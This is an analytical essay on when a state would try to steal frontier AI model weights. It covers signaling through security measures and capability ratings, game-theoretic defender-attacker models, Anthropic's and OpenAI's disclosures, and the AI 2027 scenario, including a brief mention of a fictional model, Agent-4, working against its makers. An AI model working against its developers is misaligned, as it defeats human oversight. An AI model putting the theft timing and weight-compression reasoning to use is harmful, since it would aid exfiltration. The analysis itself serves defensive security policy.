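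Some models might change the balance of power only slowly, through their effects on a country's economy or armed forces. No test at release could identify such a model, because its importance would depend on how well firms and armies used it over several years. By the time historians could identify it, freely available models would have surpassed it. If Ding is right that power comes from spreading a technology widely, there may be no single model to identify. A state that expects AI to matter mainly in this way has no signal to wait for, and would gain more by regularly stealing know-how and new models for as long as it could do so without much risk.

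## Security measures and threshold announcements as signals

A state that can't tell which model is worth stealing can watch which one the developer guards most closely. It can also follow what frontier developers announce. They publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards, and they often disclose when a model has reached or might have reached one. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

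Counter-terrorism researchers encountered the same problem in the 2000s, when governments had to decide how to protect many possible targets while potential attackers could watch them do it.

### Two models and one thief

The standard treatment is Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). As Hausken describes it in *Choosing what to protect*, the defender divides its resources between two assets, and only the defender knows how vulnerable one of them is. The attacker sees the spending before choosing where to strike. Extra spending on a vulnerable asset reduces the loss from an attack there, but it can also reveal the vulnerability and so attract an attack.

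The same dilemma arises when the secret is a target's value. Suppose a developer holds two models, one worth 4 to a thief and the other worth 20. The thief has one attempt and can't tell which model is which, but it can see how well the developer guards each. If the developer guards them equally, an attempt on either succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The thief has to guess, and the models are worth 12 on average, so its expected gain is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8.

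Now suppose the developer moves some protection from the ordinary model to the important one, so that attempts succeed 50 per cent of the time against the ordinary model and 30 per cent against the important one. The thief infers that the better-guarded model is the valuable one. It expects 0.3 × 20 = 6 from attacking that model, compared with 2 from attacking the other. The developer therefore expects to lose more than before, even though the important model is harder to steal.

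Extra protection gives the thief a clue about which model is important. If there is one ordinary model, a thief who guesses between the two gains 4.8 on average. The important model is worth 20 to the thief, so the protection makes up for the clue only if it cuts the thief's chance of success below 24 per cent (0.24 × 20 = 4.8). The protection has to be stronger when there are more ordinary models. With nine, a guess brings the thief only 2.24, and the protection has to cut the chance to about 11 per cent.

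Powell proves a related result for vulnerability. When extra spending does no more good at a vulnerable site than elsewhere, the defender should generally allocate its resources the same way whatever it knows, so that the attacker learns nothing from the allocation. Game theorists call this pooling. If extra spending does more good at the vulnerable site, the defender may do better to protect it, even though this reveals the vulnerability. The theorem would need changes to apply to value, but the example above follows the same pattern, since the developer should hide the difference when the chance of theft is 30 per cent but not when it is 20 per cent.

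All this assumes that the thief does not know which model matters. If the thief does know, the developer's expected loss under equal protection is 0.4 × 20 = 8, and moving the guards is clearly better. With the 30 per cent figure, the developer should stop treating the models alike once it thinks the chance that the thief knows is above three in eight. After a public launch, the chance is far higher than that for most capabilities, so the argument for equal protection mainly applies before outsiders have heard of a model.

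### When silence helps and when openness does

*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) concludes that a defender gains nothing from secrecy when the attacker already knows the defender's type and honest disclosure costs the least. Secrecy or deception can help only when the defender knows something the attacker does not, such as the target's value.

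Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) worked through an example of that kind in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*. The target is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. Under the defences chosen in the example, their formula gives an attack a 40 per cent chance of success, so the attacker expects 4 from a target worth 10, 8 from one worth 20, and 4.4 when it doesn't know the target's value. The outcome then depends on the cost of attacking.

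- If an attack costs 2, the attacker attacks whatever the defender discloses.
- If it costs 6, the attacker stays away while it is ignorant, because 4.4 is less than 6. It would attack if it learned that the target was worth 20.
- If it costs 4, the attacker attacks a target it can't identify. The owner of a cheap target then gains by setting itself apart, after which the attacker loses interest.

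A patient state looks like the middle case. It has one good chance at theft, and it holds back because an ordinary model is not valuable enough to justify using that chance. Evidence that a particular model is twice as valuable could be enough to make it attempt the theft.

The last case shows why developers can't keep quiet whenever it suits them. If a developer regularly reports that its models fall short of a threshold, a missing report suggests that a model may have reached it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High for cyber ability and no higher. If it had published no rating for the next model, outsiders would have wondered why.

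In the version of the model where the attacker can see last period's defences, a defender can benefit from secrecy for only one period. In the version where the attacker can't see them, Zhuang and colleagues found a case in which the defender deceived the attacker in both periods. An intruder who can read the security team's plans is closer to the first version, and a state that watches a developer from outside is closer to the second.

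In other models, defenders benefit from revealing their defences. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, found that owners of well-protected systems can deter attackers by showing how strong their protection is, since attackers who want money prefer easier targets. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, concluded that a defender should prefer to make its allocation of defences public rather than keep it secret, because it can use visible defences to steer attackers.

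Both results rely on the attacker having another target. Diverting the attacker benefits a single company, but in a country with a handful of frontier developers it may only move the theft from one to another, unless all of them are about equally hard to steal from. A patient state can also delay its attempt, and neither model includes this option.

In a model of cyber deterrence by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), a defender can sometimes deter attacks with noisy signals, but in another equilibrium it does better by inducing more attacks. A developer with convincing decoys might be in that position, since an intruder who goes after fake weights reveals its presence. Anthropic listed fake model weights among its planned security measures in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026).

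### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025

Anthropic's framework assigns models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own standard for security and preventing misuse. Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, whose security measures Anthropic describes as defences against opportunistic theft. It then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out the need because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training who want such weapons.

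Anthropic also published that its ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state programmes that target organisations broadly. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and what the company calls sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic widened this last exclusion, which had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

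The standard excludes state attackers, but several of the more than 100 new controls Anthropic described would still hinder them. A second person has to approve access to the weights, for example, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop a state.

A foreign intelligence service could learn from Anthropic's reason for excluding the strongest attackers. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, so it judged that a state with its own weapons experts had little to gain from the model in that field. By the same logic, if Anthropic announced that its protections had to stop targeted state operations, that would be a much stronger signal.

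Activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 also distinguished it from Claude Sonnet 4, which was released at the same time but kept under ASL-2. This gave attackers little new information, because Anthropic also published test results showing that Opus 4 was stronger. The company was more careful with the details that would help an attacker most, and withheld specifics of the weapons scenarios it had studied to avoid encouraging attempts. Anthropic has since kept ASL-3 safeguards in force for the relevant models, so the label no longer distinguishes between them.

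### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings, 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two upper levels for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is High if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

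GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. The rating was precautionary and came with the launch, and OpenAI had already disclosed that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. A thief learned almost nothing from the rating beyond what the release alone would have revealed.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, a day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not released. OpenAI named the model in the post and disclosed that it was adding encryption and other protection for the weights, and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

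Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold. The company was applying its strictest security to work involving Astra and to other cyber work, an example of tiered protection.

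On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Testers had seen the model turn previously unknown flaws into a full compromise of a hardened browser. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company declined to say when it would release the model. The rollout began two days later.

| Date | What the developer disclosed | Days before release |
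|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic protects Opus 4 under ASL-3, with targeted state attacks out of scope | 0 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra exists, may be Critical, and is getting stronger weight protection | 27 |
| 18 August 2026 | The largest training run is on hold | 16 |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical; the large run restarted on 28 August | 2 |

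The August post gave a state outside the company a head start of up to 27 days. If stealing the weights takes 30 days from the decision, as in the earlier calculation for Mythos Preview, a state that acted on the post would have had them on 6 September, and one that waited for the release would have had them on 3 October. Meanwhile, OpenAI strengthened its defences. If the new controls lengthened a theft by more than 27 days, the state would have got the weights later than if OpenAI had neither announced the rating nor added the controls. OpenAI could also have added the controls without announcing the rating, which would have denied the state the head start as well.

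The disclosure about training may matter more to a state that is prepared to wait. The paused run was for future versions of Astra, so readers of the September post learned that a successor was in training and when the work had resumed, which Astra's release would not have revealed. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, which suggests that a thief who could remove the safeguards would get much more from the weights than a customer gets from the product.

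Even so, a Critical rating is a poor guide to whether a model is decisive, because it covers cyber ability and defenders got Astra too. A patient state would most like to know when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was finding that threshold increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. By then it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise is a form of pooling, whether or not Anthropic intended it, because a new report no longer shows that the model it covers is unusual.

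### What the law requires

None of the main disclosure rules required OpenAI to publish its August post. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for signatories to define which attackers their security should withstand and to report on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office by the time those models go on the market. Any summary they publish can leave out material that would weaken their security or expose commercial secrets.

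California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

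These public reports are due at release, so they add little to what a thief can learn by using the product. California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including unreleased ones, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers must also publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. A developer that rewrote its security rules because of an unreleased model could therefore reveal that the model exists, although it could word the justification broadly.

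### The case for announcing anyway

A state with a well-placed insider gains nothing from an announcement. Pausing much of the internal work on a model, as OpenAI did in August, also involves so many employees, contractors and testing partners that news of the pause would probably leak, as Anthropic's draft about Mythos Preview did. Most announcements so far have come at launch or after the developer had begun to strengthen its defences.

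Public announcements also have uses that a purely military defender can ignore. Outside testers need to know what they are handling, and OpenAI wanted government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra and planned to advise outside testers on securing the riskier evaluations. Customers need to know why a task might stop halfway, which OpenAI warned could happen even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic hoped that other developers would learn from its account of ASL-3. Without public ratings, nobody outside a company can check whether it keeps the promises in its framework.

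When an attacker is willing to wait, warning about an unreleased model has a drawback that a report at launch does not. The public did not need all the facts in OpenAI's August post at once. People could have weighed the risk nearly as well if OpenAI had said that an upcoming model might be Critical, without naming the model or saying how far the tightening of security had progressed.

### Ways to give away less

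The theory first suggests uniform early hardening, or protecting every model above a modest capability level as if it were the important one. The developer has to begin before the important model exists, because otherwise thieves could infer from the date of the change which model matters. Anthropic came close to this when it activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. It reserved the right to remove them if the model proved less dangerous, but removing them would have undone some of the benefit by showing thieves which model to ignore.

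OpenAI wrote that its new requirements had brought great cost and delays to its research. Its monitoring alone uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference (running of models) that it covers. This monitoring guards more against misbehaving models than against thieves, but it gives a sense of scale. Monitoring a quarter of a company's inference would add an overhead of 5 per cent of the total, and monitoring all of it would add 20 per cent. Companies racing each other will be tempted to protect only what they must.

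Delaying publication is less burdensome. A developer could withhold a threshold decision until release, or publish on a fixed schedule so that attackers learn nothing from a report's date. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, cover all its deployed models together, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for redactions and outside reviewers. But the company also publishes updates on individual models between the regular reports, and an unscheduled update draws attention to that model. Delay also leaves the public uninformed while a developer uses a dangerous model internally, which is when outside pressure might do the most good.

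Confidential reporting to a government avoids some of that, because officials can act on information the public can't see. But it also creates a list of the most important unreleased models, held on government networks. Chinese hackers have entered three American national laboratories, so a state might find the list easier to steal than the weights. Officials may also have less reason than journalists or rival companies to challenge a developer's account.

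A developer could also create noise by applying its strictest protection to a few ordinary models, or plant fake weights as decoys, without telling the public anything untrue. It could not safely issue false ratings, because California prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company caught doing so would lose the trust of the regulators and testers it depends on.

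Delayed publication and confidential reporting keep information from outsiders but not from an intruder already in the developer's network. Uniform protection and decoys can mislead even that intruder, because the level of security no longer shows which model is important. The intruder could still read staff messages to see which model people were excited about.

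## How scenario exercises portray the decision to steal

The most detailed portrayal of a state choosing when to steal is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It narrates the development of AI month by month until it reaches superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In the story, the leading American developer is OpenBrain and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent.

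### One chance, in mid-2026

In the story, China's best models trail OpenBrain's by six months in mid-2026, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its leaders start merging Chinese AI research into one national effort, while its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. The agencies think they can succeed, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security. The leaders can take Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance to steal one.

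| Model | Appears | Speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, compared with people alone | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times in early 2026 | Considers stealing it in mid-2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Steals it in February 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 times by June | Learns its design from spies |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Learns of the plans for it from spies |

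AI 2027 never shows China's leaders deciding to wait, but they do not take Agent-1. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, but according to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials know about it, and several of them are spies, often coerced. China's leaders recognise the model's importance within about a month and order the theft. That is a quick judgement, given that Anthropic's own staff overrated Mythos Preview in its first weeks. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails, because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places.

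China's patience makes sense given the story's numbers. Agent-1 would have made Chinese research about 50 per cent faster, and Agent-2 makes OpenBrain's three times as fast, so the gain from Agent-2 is four times as large. Under the rule for two generations, with a discount rate of 0.9, a state that is sure to lose its access by stealing should wait if it has better than a 28 per cent chance of keeping that access until Agent-2 exists. If it has an even chance of keeping its access after the first theft, this threshold rises to 78 per cent. The case for waiting therefore depends mostly on the premise that China has only one chance to steal.

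By the same numbers, China may have acted too early. Agent-3 appears a month after the theft, and OpenBrain adopts its strictest controls only after losing Agent-2. But the American government had already added security requirements when OpenBrain showed it Agent-2, so China's leaders could not have known whether waiting longer would get them a better model or leave them in Russia's position.

China is still behind after the theft. By August 2027 DeepCent trails OpenBrain by two months and is progressing at half its pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. The theft matters most for its effect on the Americans. In October a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against its makers, and the main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

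### The security assumptions

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) sets out the story's security assumptions, adapting RAND's five security levels to weight theft. A developer is at a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping attackers of matching strength from stealing the weights in under two months. OpenBrain is at level 2 until the end of 2025 and level 3 during 2026. China's theft prompts it to move to level 4, and it reaches level 5 in December 2027. Dean expects getting from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months, even with help from AI systems and the government treating the work as a top priority.

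The first security fixes after the theft are partial. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the simplest robust fix would be to close every high-bandwidth connection out of OpenBrain's data centres. But the centres that train models together have to exchange weights quickly, so OpenBrain keeps those links open and adds monitoring and encryption.

By May 2027 OpenBrain has closed many of the other connections. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, and copying them in another theft like the first would now take more than three months, at no more than about 110 gigabytes a day. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not claim that these restrictions would stop a top-priority Chinese operation with a budget of $1 billion and 1,000 experts, but they assume that American intelligence agencies would see such an operation coming.

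AI 2027 describes the upload limits as a relatively quick fix that would barely slow progress, yet OpenBrain did not adopt them before it lost Agent-2. One of the scenario's notes gives a reason that applies to early 2026, when OpenBrain's security staff are capable but the company mostly blocks them from introducing policies that could slow research.

Several of Dean's assumptions rest on informal polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. In a second poll, in January 2025, ten participants put the chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month at 47 per cent. Dean raised this estimate because he expected more government scrutiny in his scenario, and assumed that the government would find out in time.

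In the story, OpenBrain notices the theft as it happens, when one of its AI systems flags an unusual transfer. The poll makes detection look less than certain. A thief with a fair chance of going unnoticed has less reason to save its access for later.

### Why China does not steal again

Readers asked why China steals Agent-2 but not Agent-3 or Agent-4. In a public exchange after the scenario came out, one of its contributors agreed that a later theft was very plausible and said the choice had been a "toss up" when the scenario was written. He remembered two main reasons for stopping at one theft. First, OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare and carry out. Second, China was only two to three months behind throughout 2027, so it had little to gain from another theft.

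The two reasons depend on each other. If China can build its own equivalent of Agent-3 two months after OpenBrain, a theft that takes three months would get it the model a month after it had built its own. If the theft took two weeks, it would be worthwhile, especially given how fast AI advances in the story. In August OpenBrain makes about 25 months of ordinary progress on algorithms every month, while DeepCent makes about ten. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect that gap to widen, so the contributor's second reason becomes weaker as the year goes on. Some Chinese officials propose another attempt that August, perhaps by physically entering a data centre.

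Another participant in the exchange, who had commented on drafts of the scenario, had become less confident in upload limits. He expected developers to rely more on smaller models that gain much of their ability late in training, and he thought thieves might be able to compress a model more than the scenario allowed. A limit that delays the theft of a 10-terabyte file for three months would delay a 2-terabyte file for only 18 days. He guessed that China would steal the results of that later training from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. He also noted that OpenBrain has only three main models in 2027 before its security becomes really good, so "twice" would already mean two of the three.

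The contributor also mentioned sabotage as an uncertainty. After the theft, the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. The story assumes that the two sides' sabotage roughly cancels out, and the contributor thought events could turn out quite differently if attackers had the advantage.

### Exercises with players

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario, described on its *About Us* page. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours, and the group has run more than 30. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

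None of these runs tests when a state would steal, because the exercise assumes the theft has already happened. It begins in April 2027, after China has taken the weights of an American company's newest model. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thinks no developer's security is likely to become good enough to stop China in the near future.

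In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, nobody plays the government that has to decide whether to steal the weights. Participants play senior officials of the US National Security Council, who face a crisis involving advanced AI, discuss options that their staffs present and recommend a response to the president. This format could show how American officials might react to news of a theft.

### The scenario and 2026

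The theft in the story is set in February 2027, so nobody can grade it yet. The AI Futures Project has graded much of what leads up to it, first in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and again in an August 2026 review.

| | In the scenario | The group's own grading |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of progress | | About 65 per cent of the scenario's pace in February 2026, 70 to 90 per cent in August |
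| China's distance behind the leader, mid-2026 | 6 months | About 7 months |
| Other American companies' distance behind the leader | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| OpenBrain's security, mid-2026 | RAND's level 3 | Anthropic and OpenAI do not deserve level 3, though their weights may be better protected |
| China centralises AI research | Begins mid-2026 | Apparently has not happened |

In August, the AI Futures Project calculated that if progress ran at three-quarters of the scenario's pace, coding would be automated in mid-2027 instead of March. A model like Agent-2, which comes about two months before that milestone in the scenario, would then appear in the spring. The forecasters' median dates have been later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November the group was again forecasting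 an intelligence explosion in 2027. Since August its forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows development, although OpenAI did so that month.

The group graded the section about China's awakening, in which Chinese leaders weigh the theft, as a miss. Its evidence was that outsiders would probably have heard if China had merged its AI companies, but they would be much less likely to hear about a plan to steal weights. The grade is therefore evidence against the political setting of the decision, but it doesn't show whether anyone in Beijing has faced that decision.

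In the story, one developer is months ahead of the others, so China has one target and perhaps one attempt. In reality, several American companies have models of about the same quality. A state that loses access to one company could try another, unless the first theft led all of them to tighten security. The premise of a single chance is therefore weaker than it was in April 2025.

AI hacking ability seems to be ahead of the scenario, even though AI's contribution to research is behind it. Dean projected that by December 2026 OpenBrain's best model would complete half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours, or 25 hours of expert work. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could already complete AISI's 20-hour simulated network in most attempts, though there were no human defenders to stop it. American officials in the scenario are most interested in Agent-2's hacking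 ability, so a real state that judged models the same way might have seen one worth stealing in 2026.

### A coherent story and a likely one

Kokotajlo and his co-authors intended *AI 2027* as a detailed prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they tried to say what was most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. He gives the specific goals they assigned to their AI systems perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. He adds that choosing the most likely event at every step would also mislead, because a long story would then contain too few surprises.

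The writers settled on a number of thefts although the choice was close to even. Readers who find each step believable can easily overestimate how likely the whole story is. If a story needs five things to happen and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, all five happen only about 17 per cent of the time.

Writing the story forced choices that a general argument can leave open. China needs spies who can tell it within weeks that Agent-2 matters, a route into OpenBrain that lasts from mid-2026 to February 2027, and a target whose security barely improves in that time. These conditions can all hold at once, so a state could act as the patient attacker does without anyone behaving strangely, but changing one of them changes the ending. If OpenBrain had limited uploads a year earlier, the first theft might have been too slow to be worth much. If OpenBrain had missed the first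 theft, China would have had less reason to stop at one.

The scenario is much weaker evidence of how Chinese leaders would reason. American forecasters wrote its Chinese officials, and they have them weigh one theft against a better one later, much as a game theorist would. The Chinese government did not behave like that when it cut off rare earths over a fishing captain. If the tabletop exercise started in mid-2026, and the team playing China had to pick a date without knowing how good the next model would be or when security would improve, players would at least face the choice themselves. But with the participants the group has had so far, the result would mostly reflect what American researchers, congressional staff and journalists expect China to do.

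## What delay is worth against an attacker who waits

A developer that can't be sure of keeping a state out can still delay the first break-in, make a theft take longer, or keep removing intruders so that old access stops working. The calculation below compares how well these policies work against a state that waits. It does not come from a published source, and some of its inputs are measurements while others are assumptions.

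### Months of lead lost

Suppose that three years from now, a state decides to steal a decisive model that has existed for three months (the recognition lag). Copying the weights takes another month. The state's own developers would need 14 months to build an equivalent, the widest gap Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models. A successful theft gives the state the model four months after it first exists instead of 14, so the American developer loses ten months of its lead.

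If the state has one foothold today, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the chance that it still works in three years is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. The expected loss is 0.73 × 10 months, or 7.3 months of lead. With the average gap of seven months, the developer loses only three months of lead in a successful theft, and the expected loss is 0.73 × 3, or 2.2 months.

| Defender's policy | Chance that the state has working access | Expected loss with a 14-month gap (months) | Expected loss with a 7-month gap (months) |
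|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 73% | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Keep the state out for two more years | 90% | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Keep the state out for three and a half years | 100% | 4.0 | 0 |
| Lengthen the theft from one month to seven | 73% | 2.9 | 0 |
| Remove intruders, so that half of footholds survive each year | 12.5% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Remove intruders at that rate, when the state has five independent footholds | 49% | 4.9 | 1.5 |
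| Remove intruders at that rate and lengthen the theft to seven months, against five footholds | 49% | 1.9 | 0 |

If a state plans to start copying the weights in three years, keeping it out for the next two gains the developer nothing, because the state still gets in a year early. The expected loss even rises, because a foothold gained in two years has to survive for only one year. In practice, a state that lost an early foothold would often have found another by then, so the difference in expected loss is probably close to zero. If the state gets in only after three and a half years, it starts copying six months late, and the developer gains six months.

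Each extra month that the copy takes preserves a month of lead, until the rival would have caught up anyway. With a 14-month gap, that happens when the copy takes 11 months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, putting the American lead at six to nine months. If he is right, stealing an ordinary model becomes pointless once the copy takes three to six months. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. In that case, there would be little lead left to protect. A decisive model that its developer kept internal could have a longer lead than either estimate.

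The table understates the value of slowing a theft because it leaves out the chance of catching the thief. If the developer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the copying on any given day, a thief finishes a 30-day copy unnoticed 74 per cent of the time and a 210-day copy 12 per cent of the time.

### Making a theft slower

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and compatible with normal work. Others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping a thief.

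The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group working to make the highest security level available to AI developers. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a strict physical cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that the cap still works if other defences fail. Staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted media. The task force concedes that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

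*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a working model meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. Slowing a theft from hours to days gains the developer almost nothing in the calculation, but stretching it to a year would make it useless even to a rival 14 months behind.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights could shorten a theft from months to days. Any estimate of copying time, including the three months in *AI 2027*, therefore depends on how much a thief can compress the weights.

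### What the defender gains while the state waits

The case against delay assumes that the state does not steal the earlier models, but this restraint benefits the defender. A state that stole the newest model every seven months would be about 3.5 months ahead of its own developers on average, a lead it gives up by waiting three years.

The gain depends on close monitoring. If a developer relaxed its monitoring because it believed the state was waiting anyway, the state would lose its reason to wait and could start copying one model after another.

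A state that waits to steal weights can still collect know-how, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could get it. The developer may keep its lead in finished models while a rival learns how to build them.

Making access harder to keep can also force the state to choose between stealing early and possibly stealing nothing. Suppose the state has one foothold that will serve for one theft, models double in value each year, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Stealing today's model is worth 1. The model available in three years is worth 8, or 5.8 after discounting, but the state can steal it only if the foothold survives until then. If 90 per cent of footholds survive each year, waiting is worth 4.3. If only half survive, waiting is worth 0.73, so the state should steal now. The developer then loses a model worth an eighth as much as the one it most wanted to protect.

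That trade is good for a country worried about a rival's power but worse for one worried about misuse, because the theft happens three years sooner.

The strongest reply to the critique is that the defender can use the delay to improve security. A delay that ends before the planned theft is worthless only if security is no better when it ends. A developer building much stronger protection needs to keep the state out only until that protection works, which could be years before a decisive model exists.

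Suppose the stronger protection will take two years to build. A state with a 30 per cent chance of getting in each year would have a 51 per cent chance of getting in before the protection was ready. Ordinary improvements that cut the yearly chance to 10 per cent would lower the two-year chance to 19 per cent. These figures assume that the developer doesn't find and remove any intruders in the meantime. They matter most if the new protection can keep intruders out but can't evict those already inside.

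### Replacement access and unused time

A state that loses a foothold can look for another. In the single-foothold case, removing half of all intruders each year left the state with a 12.5 per cent chance of working access after three years. If the state also has a 30 per cent chance each year of replacing access it has lost, that rises to 38 per cent. If defenders remove only 10 per cent of intruders each year, the same chance of replacement raises the figure from 73 to 80 per cent. The higher removal rate therefore still roughly halves the state's chances, but defenders have to maintain it for as long as the state keeps trying.

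An attacker with several footholds also has less reason to steal early. In the earlier example, if the attacker has five footholds and half survive each year, waiting three years is worth 2.8, compared with 1 for an immediate theft that leads the developer to find all five.

The 49 per cent chance that at least one of five footholds survives assumes that they fail independently, which is probably untrue of footholds inside one company. Suppose each still has an even chance of surviving the year, but most losses come from overhauls that close all five at once, which the developer has a 40 per cent chance of carrying out each year. The chance that any survives three years then falls to 21 per cent. Against a state with many ways in, a developer therefore gains more from replacing whole systems than from removing the same number of footholds one at a time.

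Replacement has its own risk. One AI safety researcher notes in an online essay that a company's new internal tools have far fewer users than popular public software, so fewer people will have found their flaws. He expects AI to help find flaws in both, but thinks the gap will last at least a couple of years.

Developers also may not use the time they gain. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm a theft would cause, and that a company falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Companies do sometimes accept slower progress, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused work on Astra that fell short of its new requirements.

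Strict security can reduce how much safety research a country gets done in each extra month the security provides. The same safety researcher expects strict controls to slow safety work more than other AI research, because much safety research requires many people to experiment on the newest models. Staff would wait for approval before running experiments, share fewer results with other teams and have limited use of the best models in their own work.

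### Two years against a top-priority effort

One participant in an online debate about weight security proposed calling protection "state-proof" if even a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He considered this standard roughly equal to SL5.

A sceptic who had worked in formal security replied that no measures could protect a file in use that well. He thought RAND's list left out standard spying techniques, and that no company would adopt it anyway, because its rules on isolation and suppliers were too strict. In his experience, organisations that learned what real assurance required usually put in something much weaker and pretended it was equivalent. He preferred to prepare for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, since they would have to admit that their defences would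 probably fail.

This is one person's view, but RAND's interviewees disagreed just as widely. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states.

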